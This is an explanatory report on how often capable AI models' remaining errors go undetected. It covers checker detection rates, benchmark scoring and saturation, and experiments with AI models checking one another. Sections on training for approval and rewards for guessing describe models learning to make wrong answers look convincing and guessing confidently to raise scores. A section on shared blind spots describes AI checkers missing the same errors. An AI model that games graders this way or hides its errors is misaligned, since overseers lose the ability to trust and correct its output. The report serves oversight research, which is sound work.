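# Detecting the remaining errors of highly capable AI models, and the limits of aggregate benchmark scores

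## Residual errors, checking and benchmark scores

A residual error is a mistake that an AI model still makes after its developers have trained, tested and released it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, make fewer such mistakes than they did a few years ago, so people give them longer and more consequential work. Researchers want to know how often residual errors occur and how often anyone notices them. One rate can rise while the other falls, and a model's score on standard tests, the usual published measure, covers only how often errors occur.

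Suppose a company gives a model a spreadsheet of 40,000 sales records and asks for last year's total in each region. The model writes a short script to add up the sales. If the script stops with an error message when it reaches a cell containing "n/a" instead of an amount, the company gets no table and loses a few minutes while the model tries again. But suppose the script instead skips any row whose amount it cannot read as a number. The southern office writes its amounts with a decimal comma, so the script drops every southern sale with cents in it, and the southern total comes out €3 million too low. The table still has the same columns and rounding as a correct one, with sensible commentary underneath.

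Both are residual errors. The wrong total is also a silent failure, meaning an output that is wrong but looks finished and correct, unlike a crash, a refusal or visible nonsense. The IEEE Computer Society, a professional association, applies the term to plausible-looking code from AI coding assistants. Whether someone notices a silent failure depends partly on what they know. A sales director who knows the southern region would probably question a figure that is €3 million short, but a new analyst might paste it into a slide without checking it.

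The generator is the model that produces an answer. The checker is the person or model that judges the answer without an official solution to compare it with. Papers usually call an AI checker a verifier. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as a task in which the verifier receives a problem and a response, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. Human checkers may also ask questions, fix small problems and let others go, but they too end up either using the output or sending it back.

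### The four outcomes of a check

An output is right or wrong, and the checker accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. The numbers below are invented and describe 1,000 outputs from one generator, 200 of them wrong.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Output is wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

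This checker rejects 140 of the 200 wrong outputs, so its error detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, is 70%. Its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, is 30%. The undetected error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong and pass the check, here 60 in 1,000, or 6%. It equals the error rate (20%) multiplied by the false acceptance rate (30%). The error rate among accepted outputs is slightly higher, at 60 in 820, or about 7.3%, because it excludes the 180 outputs that the checker rejected.

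The 40 correct outputs that the checker rejected also matter, because someone has to redo or defend them. A checker that rejected everything would have a perfect error detection rate but be useless. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of correct answers that a checker accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. In the table, these shares are 95% and 70%, so the balanced accuracy is 82.5%.

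Papers tend to use other names for these quantities. Zhou and colleagues call an accepted answer a "positive", so their true negative rate is the error detection rate, and a false positive is a wrong answer that was accepted. In medicine and in bug-finding software, a positive normally means that a fault was found, so a false positive is a false alarm, which is the opposite mistake. This report uses the plain names from here on because they mean the same thing in every field.

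### Two claims about better models

As generators improve, each remaining error can become harder to detect without more errors going undetected in total. In that case the false acceptance rate goes up but the undetected error rate does not, though it is easy to confuse the two.

If a newer generator replaces the one in the table and errs 50 times in 1,000, and the same checker catches only 20 of those errors, the error detection rate falls from 70% to 40%. Each error is then much more likely to get through, but the number that get through falls from 60 to 30. If the newer generator erred 150 times instead, with the same 40% detection rate, 90 errors would get through, so the total would rise too. The false acceptance rate doubles from 30% to 60% in both cases, so fewer errors get through only if the generator's error rate falls by more than half.

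In practice, the share of errors that a checker misses can more than double. On mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that the AI checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weaker generator but only 17% of those from a stronger one. The share of wrong solutions it accepted therefore rose from 32% to 83%, a factor of about 2.6. With that checker, the stronger generator would have to make fewer than 39 errors for every 100 the weaker one makes for the undetected error rate to fall. Determining whether it does requires both generators' error rates on the same kind of problem, as well as the detection figures.

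The total number of undetected errors can rise even as the rate per output falls, if people use the model more. Suppose an office used to ask for 1,000 analyses a year, 6% of which had undetected errors. If it now asks for 5,000 because the new model is cheap and usually right, and the rate falls to 3%, the number of bad analyses rises from 60 to 150 a year, although each analysis is half as likely to be one of them. A claim that there are "more errors" therefore needs to specify whether it means the total or the rate per output.

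### How a benchmark produces a score

Error rates for AI models mostly come from benchmarks. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark as test data together with a metric. Each test item has an input and a desired output, and the metric scores the model's performance across the items, usually as a single number.

For a mathematics question, a program compares the model's answer with an official one. For a programming task, the model's code must commonly pass a set of tests. A legal memo or a research summary can be right in many ways, so the grader, often another language model, marks it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its guide *Best Practice* (2026) has a stricter definition of a rubric, in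 which evaluators develop it with experts in the field and set explicit criteria for each level of the mark. The guide also advises evaluators to compare automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

A benchmark's grader usually has the official answer or test, which a checker lacks. The wrong southern total would be a silent failure in the office, but a benchmark grader would give it a zero because the grader has the right figure. A score therefore estimates how often a model errs on the benchmark's items, but it doesn't measure how many of those errors a person without the answer key would have caught.

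Benchmarks also contain label errors, which are items whose official answer or test is wrong. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong sorts flawed items into ambiguous questions, incorrect answer keys and grading faults, such as a grader that rejects "4.00" when the key has "4". Any of these flaws can cause a correct response to be marked wrong.

Evaluators then average the grader's marks. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, says they often report a single accuracy figure, the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items. It distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, and generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions from which they are sampled. Generalised accuracy has a wider margin of error, so two models can differ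 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Buyers nearly always care about generalised accuracy, because they will use the model on questions that aren't in the benchmark.

Averages from different benchmarks can be combined into an index. An average over items and an index over benchmarks are both aggregate scores. A prominent example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI first rescales the raw scores so that guessing counts as zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing earns 25%, so a raw 70% becomes 60%. Epoch AI also corrects for known label errors by counting the highest attainable score as 100%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

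The index itself borrows a method from school examinations, item response theory, which can compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and links them by

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises with capability on either side of that point. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to the published results, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and the later GPT-5 at 150. The calculation does not use any information about what the errors were.

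Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes another way to build an index. For a single field, such as law or healthcare, the testing firm weights each capability by how often it appears in that field's real tasks. This makes the index more relevant to a particular buyer's work, but frequency is a poor measure of harm. A rare task, such as working out the dose of a dangerous drug, can matter more than a hundred routine letters. Severity weighting counts each error by the harm it would do, so the missing €3 million would count far more than a misspelt column heading, whereas a plain average counts them equally. A buyer can also set an acceptance test, which a model must pass on the buyer's own tasks before anyone uses it.

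### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the top models all score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a really good model and an extremely good one both score 100% on such a test.

Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Under the formula above, a model at 145 on the index should score 48% on it and a model at 150 should score 72%. For models at 165 and 170, the same five-point difference in capability gives expected scores of about 98.4% and 99.4%. On a test of a few hundred items, that is a difference of only a few answers.

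*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, it calls the benchmark stagnant, since all the models may be stuck at a low score. It measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error.

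The count of nearly half is less reliable than the ranking of benchmarks or the finding that small tests tend to saturate more. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items, so a test of 1,000 items is treated as if it had about 32. If the top score on such a test is 95% and the fifth-best is 93%, its index is about 0.89, which is in their "high" band. Without the discount, the index would be about 0.03, which they would call low. When they dropped the discount in a sensitivity check, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark would count as saturated if its top five models were bunched together at 40%.

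Akhtar and colleagues point out that when many models score near the top of a valid benchmark, this saturation may simply mean that they can do the task. But saturation also makes the remaining failures hard to interpret. If the best model misses 3% of the items and 2% of the official answers are wrong, most of its recorded errors could be mistakes in the official answers.

Evaluators have responded with longer and harder tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates models by time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability, either 50% or 80%. Even at the 80% horizon, one attempt in five should fail. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues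 (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported from that update that recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Few people who delegate a week's work to save time will check it line by line. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, notes that double-checking can use up the hours that the tools saved. It also cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who didn't check AI-generated content, mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. When nobody checks, even obvious errors are accepted, and the false acceptance rate is 100%.

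## Why the remaining errors could be harder to detect

Even a careful checker may catch a smaller share of a better model's errors, as Zhou and colleagues found with AI checkers. There are five reasons to expect this: developers remove the errors they can see, graders reward answers that look right, people stop looking for errors they rarely meet, fewer people can judge harder work, and AI checkers share many weaknesses with the models they check. Removing visible errors can't by itself increase the number that go undetected, but the other four mechanisms could.

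### Selection

Developers test a model and train it to stop making the errors they find, but they can't do this for errors that nobody notices. Each round of training should therefore remove a larger fraction of the obvious errors than of the subtle ones, so subtle errors make up a growing share of what is left. In his essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes the end point of this process, where an organisation has kept training until it sees no more problems and any that remain are ones it can't see.

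Suppose an old model makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones in 1,000 outputs, and a checker catches 95% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones (these numbers are invented). A new model makes 4 obvious errors and 15 subtle ones, and the checker catches each kind at the same rate as before.

| | Old model: errors | Old model: undetected | New model: errors | New model: undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
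| Obvious (95% detected) | 80 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Subtle (20% detected) | 20 | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 19 | 12.2 |

Errors fall from 100 to 19, and the error detection rate falls from 80% to about 36%. Undetected errors also fall, from 20 to about 12. The subtle errors are no harder to spot than before, but they now make up 15 of the 19 errors, compared with 20 of the original 100.

The result depends on the improvement removing a much larger share of the obvious errors than of the subtle ones. If it had cut both kinds by four fifths, leaving 16 obvious errors and 4 subtle ones, the checker would still catch 80%. A general gain in ability, such as better arithmetic, might well do that. Training against an answer key also penalises a subtly wrong total as heavily as an absurd one. The shift towards subtle errors should be strongest where developers look for errors the way users do,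 by reading the output for anything that looks wrong.

### The break-even condition

With e for the error rate and f for the false acceptance rate, the undetected error rate, e × f, rises from the old model to the new one only if

f(new) / f(old) > e(old) / e(new).

More errors get through only if the false acceptance rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In the invented example, the false acceptance rate grows from 20% to about 64%, a factor of 3.2, while the error rate shrinks by a factor of 5.3, so fewer errors get through.

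Since f can't exceed 100%, fewer errors will get through whenever the new model's error rate is below the old model's undetected error rate, even if the checker catches none of them. In that case, nobody needs to measure the new detection rate. The new model above just meets this condition, with 19 errors in total against the 20 that used to get through. The condition is harder to meet for an organisation that already checked well. If its reviewers missed only 2% of the old model's errors, f could grow fifty-fold, so errors would have to fall more than fifty-fold to guarantee an improvement.

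Selection alone can't increase the number of errors that get through, because it only removes errors. That number rises only if the new model makes a larger number of subtle errors than the old one did, or if checkers get worse at catching errors of a given kind.

### Training for approval

Training can also turn obvious errors into subtle ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce outputs that get higher ratings. Because raters sometimes accept wrong answers, this training could make the model's wrong answers more convincing as well as making it right more often.

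The ratings don't show developers whether a model is making fewer errors or has only become more convincing. If e is the error rate, and raters approve a share s of right outputs and a share f of wrong ones, they approve (1 − e)s + ef of all outputs. When e is 20%, s is 95% and f is 30%, they approve 82%. Halving the error rate would raise this to 88.5%, but so would leaving the error rate at 20% and making the wrong outputs convincing enough that raters approve 62.5% of them. Undetected errors, which start at 6% of outputs, would fall to 3% in the first case and rise to 12.5% in the second.

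Wentworth compares RLHF to a software executive paying developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers still have the same failures. He adds that selection pressure is enough to cause this, even if nobody deliberately hides anything.

Training can fix most of a model's errors and still increase the number a checker misses, if it makes a few of the others harder to detect. In the invented example, suppose training fixes 70 of the old model's 80 obvious errors and makes the other 10 subtle. Total errors fall from 100 to 30, but the number the checker misses rises from 20 to 24. If training either fixed each of the 80 obvious errors or made it subtle, the checker would miss more errors than before whenever more than 5 became subtle.

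This argument depends on weaknesses that raters do seem to have. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model that stands in for them during training inherits this preference. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several models' answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-formed wrong answers pass. But each round changed both the tasks and the scoring form, so it is hard to tell how much the density contributed.

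There is also contrary evidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which RLHF reduced hallucinations (plausible falsehoods), including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The incentive to be convincing also depends on the grader. If the grader has a reliable answer key, f is zero and a convincing wrong answer gets no credit.

### Rewards for guessing

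Benchmarks with an answer key can still encourage guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and none if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues show that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

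Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 benchmark questions correctly and says "I don't know" to the other 20. Another is identical except that it guesses on those 20 and gets 2 right. The first scores 80 and the second 82, but the second now has 18 wrong answers that look like its correct ones, while all 20 of the first model's failures are visible.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

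p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model should answer when its confidence is above the threshold and abstain otherwise. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper lists 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) With the 50% threshold, the guesser above would score 64 and the cautious model would still score 80.

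Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a falsehood. These grading rules don't show how strongly developers tune their models to the scores. They explain why a model answers when it could have abstained, but not whether anyone can catch the mistake. If a model guesses someone's birthday, a reader who looks it up will easily catch the error, but nothing in the answer indicates that it needs checking.

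### Rarity

People who check a reliable model's work find few errors, and can reasonably become less suspicious. For example, a reviewer might find an odd-looking subtotal, of a kind that is four times as common in wrong reports as in right ones. If 20% of reports are wrong, the oddity raises the chance that this one is wrong to 50%, and she should probably investigate. If only 2% are wrong, the chance is about 7.5%, and she may decide that the same oddity isn't worth an hour of her time.

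Psychologists have studied this effect in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a baggage scan. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people see rare targets as well as common ones but need to be surer before reporting them. A leading account adds a threshold at which people give up the search. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses to lapses of attention.

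Even a large rise in the miss rate can be far too small to offset the drop in the number of targets. In Wolfe's experiment, making targets fifty times rarer raised the miss rate about four-fold, but undetected targets still fell from 35 per 1,000 trials to 3.

It is also unclear whether people checking AI output would respond similarly. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which the effect appeared only when participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. Without that feedback, the effect often disappeared, and in some classification tasks it reversed. People checking AI output usually learn whether a suspicion was justified if they investigate it, but they may never learn that they accepted an error they didn't notice. When errors are rare, most of the feedback they get will be about false alarms, which could teach them to ignore their suspicions.

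Research on automation suggests that people may also overlook AI errors. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) lists research going back to 1983, including findings that people pay less attention to automated channels and that clinicians defer to automated advice even when it is wrong. Professional training may not solve the problem, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets. Probe trials are planted targets that keep searchers alert. Planting known errors in AI output could do the same for checkers, and would also measure how many they catch.

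### Expertise

As models improve, people give them harder tasks, and fewer people can judge the results. Wentworth observes that someone who knows little about software can't easily tell a good engineer from a bad one, and the same is true of most fields. Hiring an expert to judge the work leaves a similar problem, because the buyer then has to judge the expert.

Even a capable judge can miss a problem by not thinking to look for it. In one of Wentworth's examples, a future model designs a cheap fusion generator for a home garage. The generator works as promised, but nobody asks whether it could easily become a bomb, so the model doesn't mention the risk. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that missing steps were the hardest flaws in a chain of reasoning for both people and AI models to detect. A contradiction or an invented fact appears in the text, but to notice an omission, a checker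 needs to know what should have been there.

This argument is more about changes in the work than in the model. If a company keeps asking for the same regional sales totals, the same sales directors can check them, however good the model becomes. People can also judge some results without understanding how they were produced. For instance, anyone can see whether a website loads and takes orders, though probably not whether it stores passwords safely.

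### Shared blind spots

An organisation without enough experts may use a second AI model to check the first. But if both models were trained on similar data with similar methods, the second may miss the first's mistakes for the same reasons that the first made them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. It also found that similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, which is some evidence against the explanation that accurate models agree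 more because they fail only on questions with an especially tempting wrong option.

Shared errors limit the value of a second opinion. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their separate false acceptance rates and r is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept only 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept about 4.2%.

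A common remedy is to use a checker from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models on fixed true and false claims, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing across families reduced the correlation between the checkers' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The checkers' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output instead of fixed claims.

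They also looked for shared errors without an answer key by presenting claims in opposite pairs, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. The test would therefore be least useful for consistent models, whose errors rarely show up as contradictions.

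Adding more checkers doesn't remove a common blind spot. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, assumes that a fraction c of errors is invisible to every checker in a family, and that each checker independently catches a fraction k of the rest. If someone corrects every flagged error, the error rate after m checkers is

e[c + (1 − c)(1 − k)ᵐ].

If the initial error rate is 10%, c is 20% and k is 50%, one checker reduces the error rate to 6%, three reduce it to 3%, and no number of checkers can get it below 2%. Adding checkers also increases false alarms, so if each one wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs, ten together flag about 40%. Gutiérrez concludes that going below the floor requires something other than more checkers of the same kind, such as new evidence, human expertise or a formal check.

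### A limit on every checker

Gutiérrez also treats checking as a statistical test, in which the checker has to decide whether an output came from the probability distribution of valid outputs or the distribution of invalid ones. The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions limits how well any checker can do this, by a standard result called Le Cam's method. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of outputs.

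A checker accepts some set of outputs, so the share of right outputs it accepts can exceed the share of wrong outputs it accepts by at most TV, the total variation distance between the distributions of right and wrong outputs. Its balanced accuracy is therefore at most (1 + TV)/2. If TV is 0.3, no checker can have a balanced accuracy above 65%, and one that accepts 95% of right outputs must also accept at least 65% of wrong ones. As a generator's wrong outputs become more like its right ones, TV shrinks and the limit on balanced accuracy falls.

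The limit depends on what the checker can see and use. If the full text settles whether an output is valid, the distributions of valid and invalid outputs don't overlap, so their total variation distance (TV) is 1 and the formula allows perfect checking. The limit matters when a checker sees only part of the evidence. An analyst who has only a finished sales table may be unable to tell a right total from a wrong one, but checking the total against the original records is a different and much easier test.

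### Why checking could keep up

Checking work is often easier than doing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. But he also points out that following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing a new one, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. The script that dropped the southern sales is similarly hard to check, unless the company has an independent total to compare with the script's result.

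Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the claim for base models, which are trained only on a large body of text. Under their assumptions, a base model's error rate in generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting valid statements from invalid ones. A model that errs in 10% of what it writes should therefore missort no more than about 5%. However, the invalid statements in this test are plausible errors drawn at random. The model sorts by its own probabilities, accepting any statement it would be likely enough to write, so it would accept the mistakes it is most likely to make.

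Checkers also improve, and people and models can check work together. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike points out that people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large body of code. If another model points to a possible bug, a person can much more easily decide whether it is real. This works well for bugs the model flags. When it flags nothing, the person still has to decide whether to trust that result, because the model would also flag nothing if it shared a blind spot with the model that wrote the code.

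Suppose a better checker in the invented example catches 50% of subtle errors, up from 20%. It would miss about 8 of the new model's 19 errors instead of 12, so its overall detection rate would be about 60%. It would have to catch 76% of the subtle errors to bring the overall rate back to the original 80%. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable checkers generally perform better, but how much better varies with the difficulty of the problem.

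Developers can also train models to express doubt, which makes some otherwise hidden errors visible. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B abstained more often when its confidence was low, so it has a signal it can use to decide when to answer. Without instructions, though, it kept answering until its confidence fell to about 39%. If that confidence is accurate, answers just above the cut-off are wrong about 60% of the time. When the experimenters told it what threshold to use, it only partly followed the instruction, giving its own confidence about two thirds of the weight it should have had relative to the threshold. Expressing doubt also doesn't expose errors that a model makes with high confidence, and these make up a larger share of the remaining errors when the model withholds its doubtful answers.

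In some fields a program can check a model's answers. Wei notes that once people have prepared an answer key or a thorough set of software tests, they can use it to check any number of solutions quickly. These checks are no less likely to catch an error when errors are rare or the writing is fluent. But they cover only what someone has specified, so software can pass every test and still fail on a case the tests left out.

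Wei expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, because developers can train models most effectively on such tasks. If he is right, the remaining errors will increasingly come from work that no program can check, such as legal memos and research summaries, where a person or another model has to judge whether something is wrong.

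## Experiments with AI models as checkers

Researchers can measure how well a model checks work by giving it responses to problems that have an official answer and hiding that answer from it. The researchers know which responses are wrong, so they can count how many wrong ones the model accepts.

### Fifteen models checking one another

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models at both answering problems and judging answers. Fourteen were open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, a rough measure of size, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model made 64 attempts at each of 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Each then judged a sample of every model's answers.

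A weak generator fails on many problems that a strong one solves easily, so comparing their errors directly would mix the effect of the generator with the effect of the problem. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured error detection only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once in its 64 attempts. They drew one wrong answer per problem from each generator, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

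When checking mathematics answers, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those made by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator. In all three subjects, nearly all the other checkers also caught a smaller share of errors as the generators improved. The share of right answers they accepted rose slightly, to nearly 100% for the strongest generators, so the checkers were more likely to accept a stronger generator's answer whether it was right or wrong.

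Problem difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, because the share of errors that checkers caught showed no clear trend with difficulty. Checkers did reject more right answers on harder problems, often because a checker worked out its own solution, got it wrong and then marked the response down for differing from it.

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak generators make obvious errors, while strong ones make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. In one of their examples, two people each pick one of the first six primes, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted those sums as even and concluded that the probability was 100%. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction. If Llama had instead overlooked a case at the start and calculated correctly from there, no later step would have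 looked wrong.

In a wider test, GPT-4.1-mini searched 98,782 wrong responses for contradictions, elementary mistakes and missing final answers. Stronger generators made fewer of these surface errors. This fits the selection argument, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in detection is due to the drop in surface errors. A more direct test would compare detection rates using only the responses without surface errors.

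The pattern also held with a much larger checker, Qwen3-235B, with two checkers that reasoned at length before giving a verdict, and when checkers were instructed to solve the problem first.

Some of the strong generator's "errors" may have been right answers that the benchmark marked wrong. The matching procedure would tend to keep such problems, because a wrong official answer makes every generator that solves the problem appear to fail. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe one set of a model's answers that were marked wrong, of which 16.4% were right. But label errors could explain the whole difference between 68% and 17% only if roughly four fifths of Qwen3-32B's recorded errors were right answers.

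### Whether more errors get through

This checker accepts 83% of Qwen3-32B's errors and 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Qwen3-32B must therefore make at least 61% fewer errors than Llama-3.1-8B for the checker to accept fewer errors from it.

This calculation assumes that the checker stays the same, that both generators do the same work, and that the detection rates apply to all their errors. The last assumption is the least certain, because Zhou and colleagues counted each problem once, however often a generator failed on it. In normal use, a generator makes most of its errors on the problems it finds hardest. This difference may not matter much, since detection didn't vary consistently with difficulty.

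Zhou and colleagues' approximate success rates allow a rough estimate of how many errors go undetected. On hard mathematics problems, which the average generator solved 20% to 30% of the time, Qwen3-32B solved about 60%. If the checker accepts 83% of Qwen3-32B's errors, about 33 in every 100 of its answers are undetected errors. Llama-3.1-8B would produce at most 32 undetected errors per 100 answers, even if all its answers were wrong. Switching to the stronger generator would therefore probably let more errors past the checker on these problems.

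Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of the medium problems, which the average generator solved 40% to 50% of the time, so about 17 in 100 of its answers would be undetected errors. Llama-3.1-8B would have as many undetected errors if it got 52% of its answers wrong, which is close to the average generator's error rate. On the easiest problems, Qwen3-32B made almost no errors, so very few could go undetected. The stronger generator is therefore clearly safer only on the easier problems, but people tend to give better models harder work.

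The comparison looks better for the stronger generator if someone discards rejected answers and asks for new ones, because then only the error rate among accepted answers matters. Suppose the weaker generator gets 500 of 1,000 answers wrong and the stronger one 200. At the measured rates, the checker accepts 160 wrong answers from the weaker generator and 166 from the stronger one. If it also accepts 95% of right answers, about 25% of the weaker generator's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 18% of the stronger one's. The stronger generator's rate is lower because it produces many more right answers.

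Zhou and colleagues measured this effect with GPT-4o as the checker. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B before checking, but only 2.5 points more accurate on the answers that GPT-4o accepted. Across all the problems in each subject, checking closed 30% to 50% of the accuracy gap for most pairs of generators.

### Better checkers

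Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as checkers and found that GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the generators improved. With the strongest generators, neither checker raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points. On reasoning problems, each caught fewer than half of the strongest generator's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more of them than GPT-4o did.

GPT-4o may have been too weak a checker. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested newer checkers on harder work. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time, write step-by-step solutions to 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads. These problems also address another weakness of Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which used only problems with short final answers. Most of the olympiad solutions were proofs or other open-ended answers, so a checker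 couldn't judge them by comparing a final number with its own.

Experts spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this standard, 780 steps were wrong.

Pandit and colleagues then had 29 checkers judge the steps. They report two averages of the share of right steps accepted and the share of wrong steps caught: the ordinary mean M, which is the balanced accuracy, and the harmonic mean H. Together these determine the two shares, which are

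M ± √(M(M − H)).

The shares below come from this formula.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 88% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1% | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 97% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 98% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 56.0% | 97% | 15% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 98% | 10% |

GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, which is the average of the share of wrong steps it caught and the share of correct steps it accepted. One share is 79% and the other is 94%, but the averages don't show which is which, so GPT-5 caught at least 79% of the wrong steps.

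The weak checkers failed because they accepted almost everything, whereas random guessing would have caught about half of the wrong steps. Pandit and colleagues looked at errors that another checker, Seed-OSS-36B, had missed. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only a single input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 left out one branch of a proof by cases. Both steps otherwise looked like ordinary mathematics.

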